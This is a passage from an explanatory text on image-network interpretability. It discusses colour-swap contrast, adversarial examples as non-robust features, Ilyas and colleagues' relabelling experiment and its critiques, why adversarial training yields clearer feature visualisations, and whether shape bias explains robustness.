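For an orange of colour (255, 165, 0) against a leaf of colour (60, 140, 50), the results are:

| | Orange | Leaf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 173 | 106 | 67 |
| Red and green swapped | 199 | 83 | 116 |
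| Green and blue swapped | 95 | 63 | 32 |

One swap makes the fruit stand out more from the leaf, and the other makes it stand out less. The network failed almost completely after both, so lost contrast is probably not the main reason. The colours in this example are only illustrative. Changing the hue at constant brightness would be a cleaner test.

Neither Burgert and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues used feature visualisation to predict the losses they measured on grey photographs. In the activation atlas, however, Carter and colleagues noticed that people had fairly uniform skin colour, and suspected that this reflected the training photographs. A network trained on such photographs might recognise people with other skin colours less reliably, but the atlas alone is not enough to show this, because its averaging could also make skin colours look more alike.

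### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The tiny changes that turn a photograph into an adversarial example leave the object's outline, texture and colours intact. A program can find these changes using the same kind of gradient as feature visualisation, but it starts from a photograph instead of noise and keeps the total change very small.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes often affect patterns that really do help to predict the class. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

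E[y f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images x. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min y f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose an image's outline gives a signal that averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint pattern averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A network could identify 84% of the animals from the outline and over 99% from the pattern. But a change of only 0.2 in the pattern turns a typical cat value into a typical dog value, whereas the outline would need a change of 2. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the pattern because the loss doesn't require cues to be visible to people.

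To test whether networks can learn from such patterns alone, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong:

1. They took a photograph, such as one of a cat, and chose another class, such as dog.
2. They made a tiny change that caused an ordinary network to answer "dog".
3. They labelled the altered photograph "dog", although it still looked like a cat.
4. They trained a new network on many such photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

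In one version, the new class was chosen at random. The other used a fixed rule, so that every cat became a dog, for example. Both versions used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
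| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. In the version with the fixed rule, a network that had learned from the visible animals would call ordinary cats dogs, so its accuracy should be below 10%. The actual accuracy was 43.7%, which means that the tiny changes contained information that also applied to unaltered photographs.

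Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same faint patterns. They trained five architectures on photographs altered using a ResNet50. The ResNet50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these photographs.

Gabriel Goh raised two objections. The first is that the tiny changes may also slightly affect visible features, which a network could then learn from. He found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It is less likely to explain the accuracy under the fixed rule, where the visible features still point mainly to the original class. The second is that, under the definition, a feature can count as non-robust when it merely combines a robust, useful feature with a useless, fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues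 accept this weakness but reply that networks trained on such combinations would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that not every adversarial example works in this way by constructing some that do not transfer to other networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights, and also reproduces the relabelling experiment. There is therefore evidence for both kinds of adversarial example. Neither experiment shows whether the faint patterns are shape, texture or colour.

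### Why adversarial training makes pictures clearer

Researchers had described adversarial examples by 2013, four years before *Feature Visualization*, and visualisations of ordinary networks did not lead to their discovery. The fine static in unregularised visualisations may partly show the same patterns that appear in adversarial examples. Penalties and random shifts remove much of this static, but Ilyas and colleagues warn that such methods can hide patterns that the network uses, and cite *Feature Visualization* as one example. A clean picture of fur may therefore omit part of what a unit responds to.

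Adversarial training changes the network instead of the picture. At each step, a program looks for the small change to each training image that increases the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image:

minimise E[max L(x + δ, y)]

Here L is the loss, and δ is again limited to small changes. The program can reverse a fragile pattern in every training image, so the pattern becomes unreliable.

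Ilyas and colleagues analyse how this affects the gradient in a simple model with two classes and normally distributed signals. If a signal has mean μ and variance v, its entry in an ordinary classifier's gradient is μ/v. In the earlier example, this is 1/1 = 1 for the outline and 0.1/0.001 = 100 for the faint pattern, so the gradient points almost entirely towards the pattern. Adversarial training leaves the means unchanged but replaces each variance with

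v′ = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the allowed changes get larger. If 1/λ is 1, the variances become 2.62 and 1.03, and the gradient entries become 0.38 and 0.10. The outline now has about four times as much influence as the pattern, instead of a hundredth.

Feature visualisation follows the gradient, so an image generated from the second classifier would change its outline first. This explains why adversarially trained networks can give recognisable pictures with less regularisation. The proof covers only the simple model, but it agrees with an earlier observation that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. However, the clearer pictures come from the retrained network, so they can't show which faint patterns an ordinary network uses.

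### Does using shape make a network robust?

Training on repainted photographs increases a network's preference for shape and can also make it more accurate on noisy or blurred images. Many researchers inferred that the stronger shape preference causes the improved accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* by training networks on different combinations of ordinary photographs, edge information and repainted images. They found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness. Repainting was essential for high robustness, but they concluded that the robustness came from the variety of styles and that the stronger shape bias was only a by-product.

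In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ImageNet models trained by different methods. They found that neither a model's shape bias nor measures of which spatial frequencies it uses could predict how well it generalised across different kinds of test. A correlation on one test set may therefore not hold on another.

When the carton watermark appeared, the ResNet50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet kept 71% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 65% for the standard ResNet50. But the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard model. The validation set has 50 carton photographs, so these are gains of 26 and 20 photographs. The difference is small, but there is no sign that learning to prefer shape removed the shortcut. Li and colleagues suggest that repainting can leave the watermark as visible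 as before, or make it more prominent.

Robust networks do not necessarily prefer shape. Adversarial training appeared to strengthen the preference for shape on the older cue-conflict images but not on those of Kim and colleagues, so the apparent link between robustness and shape preference depends partly on the test images.
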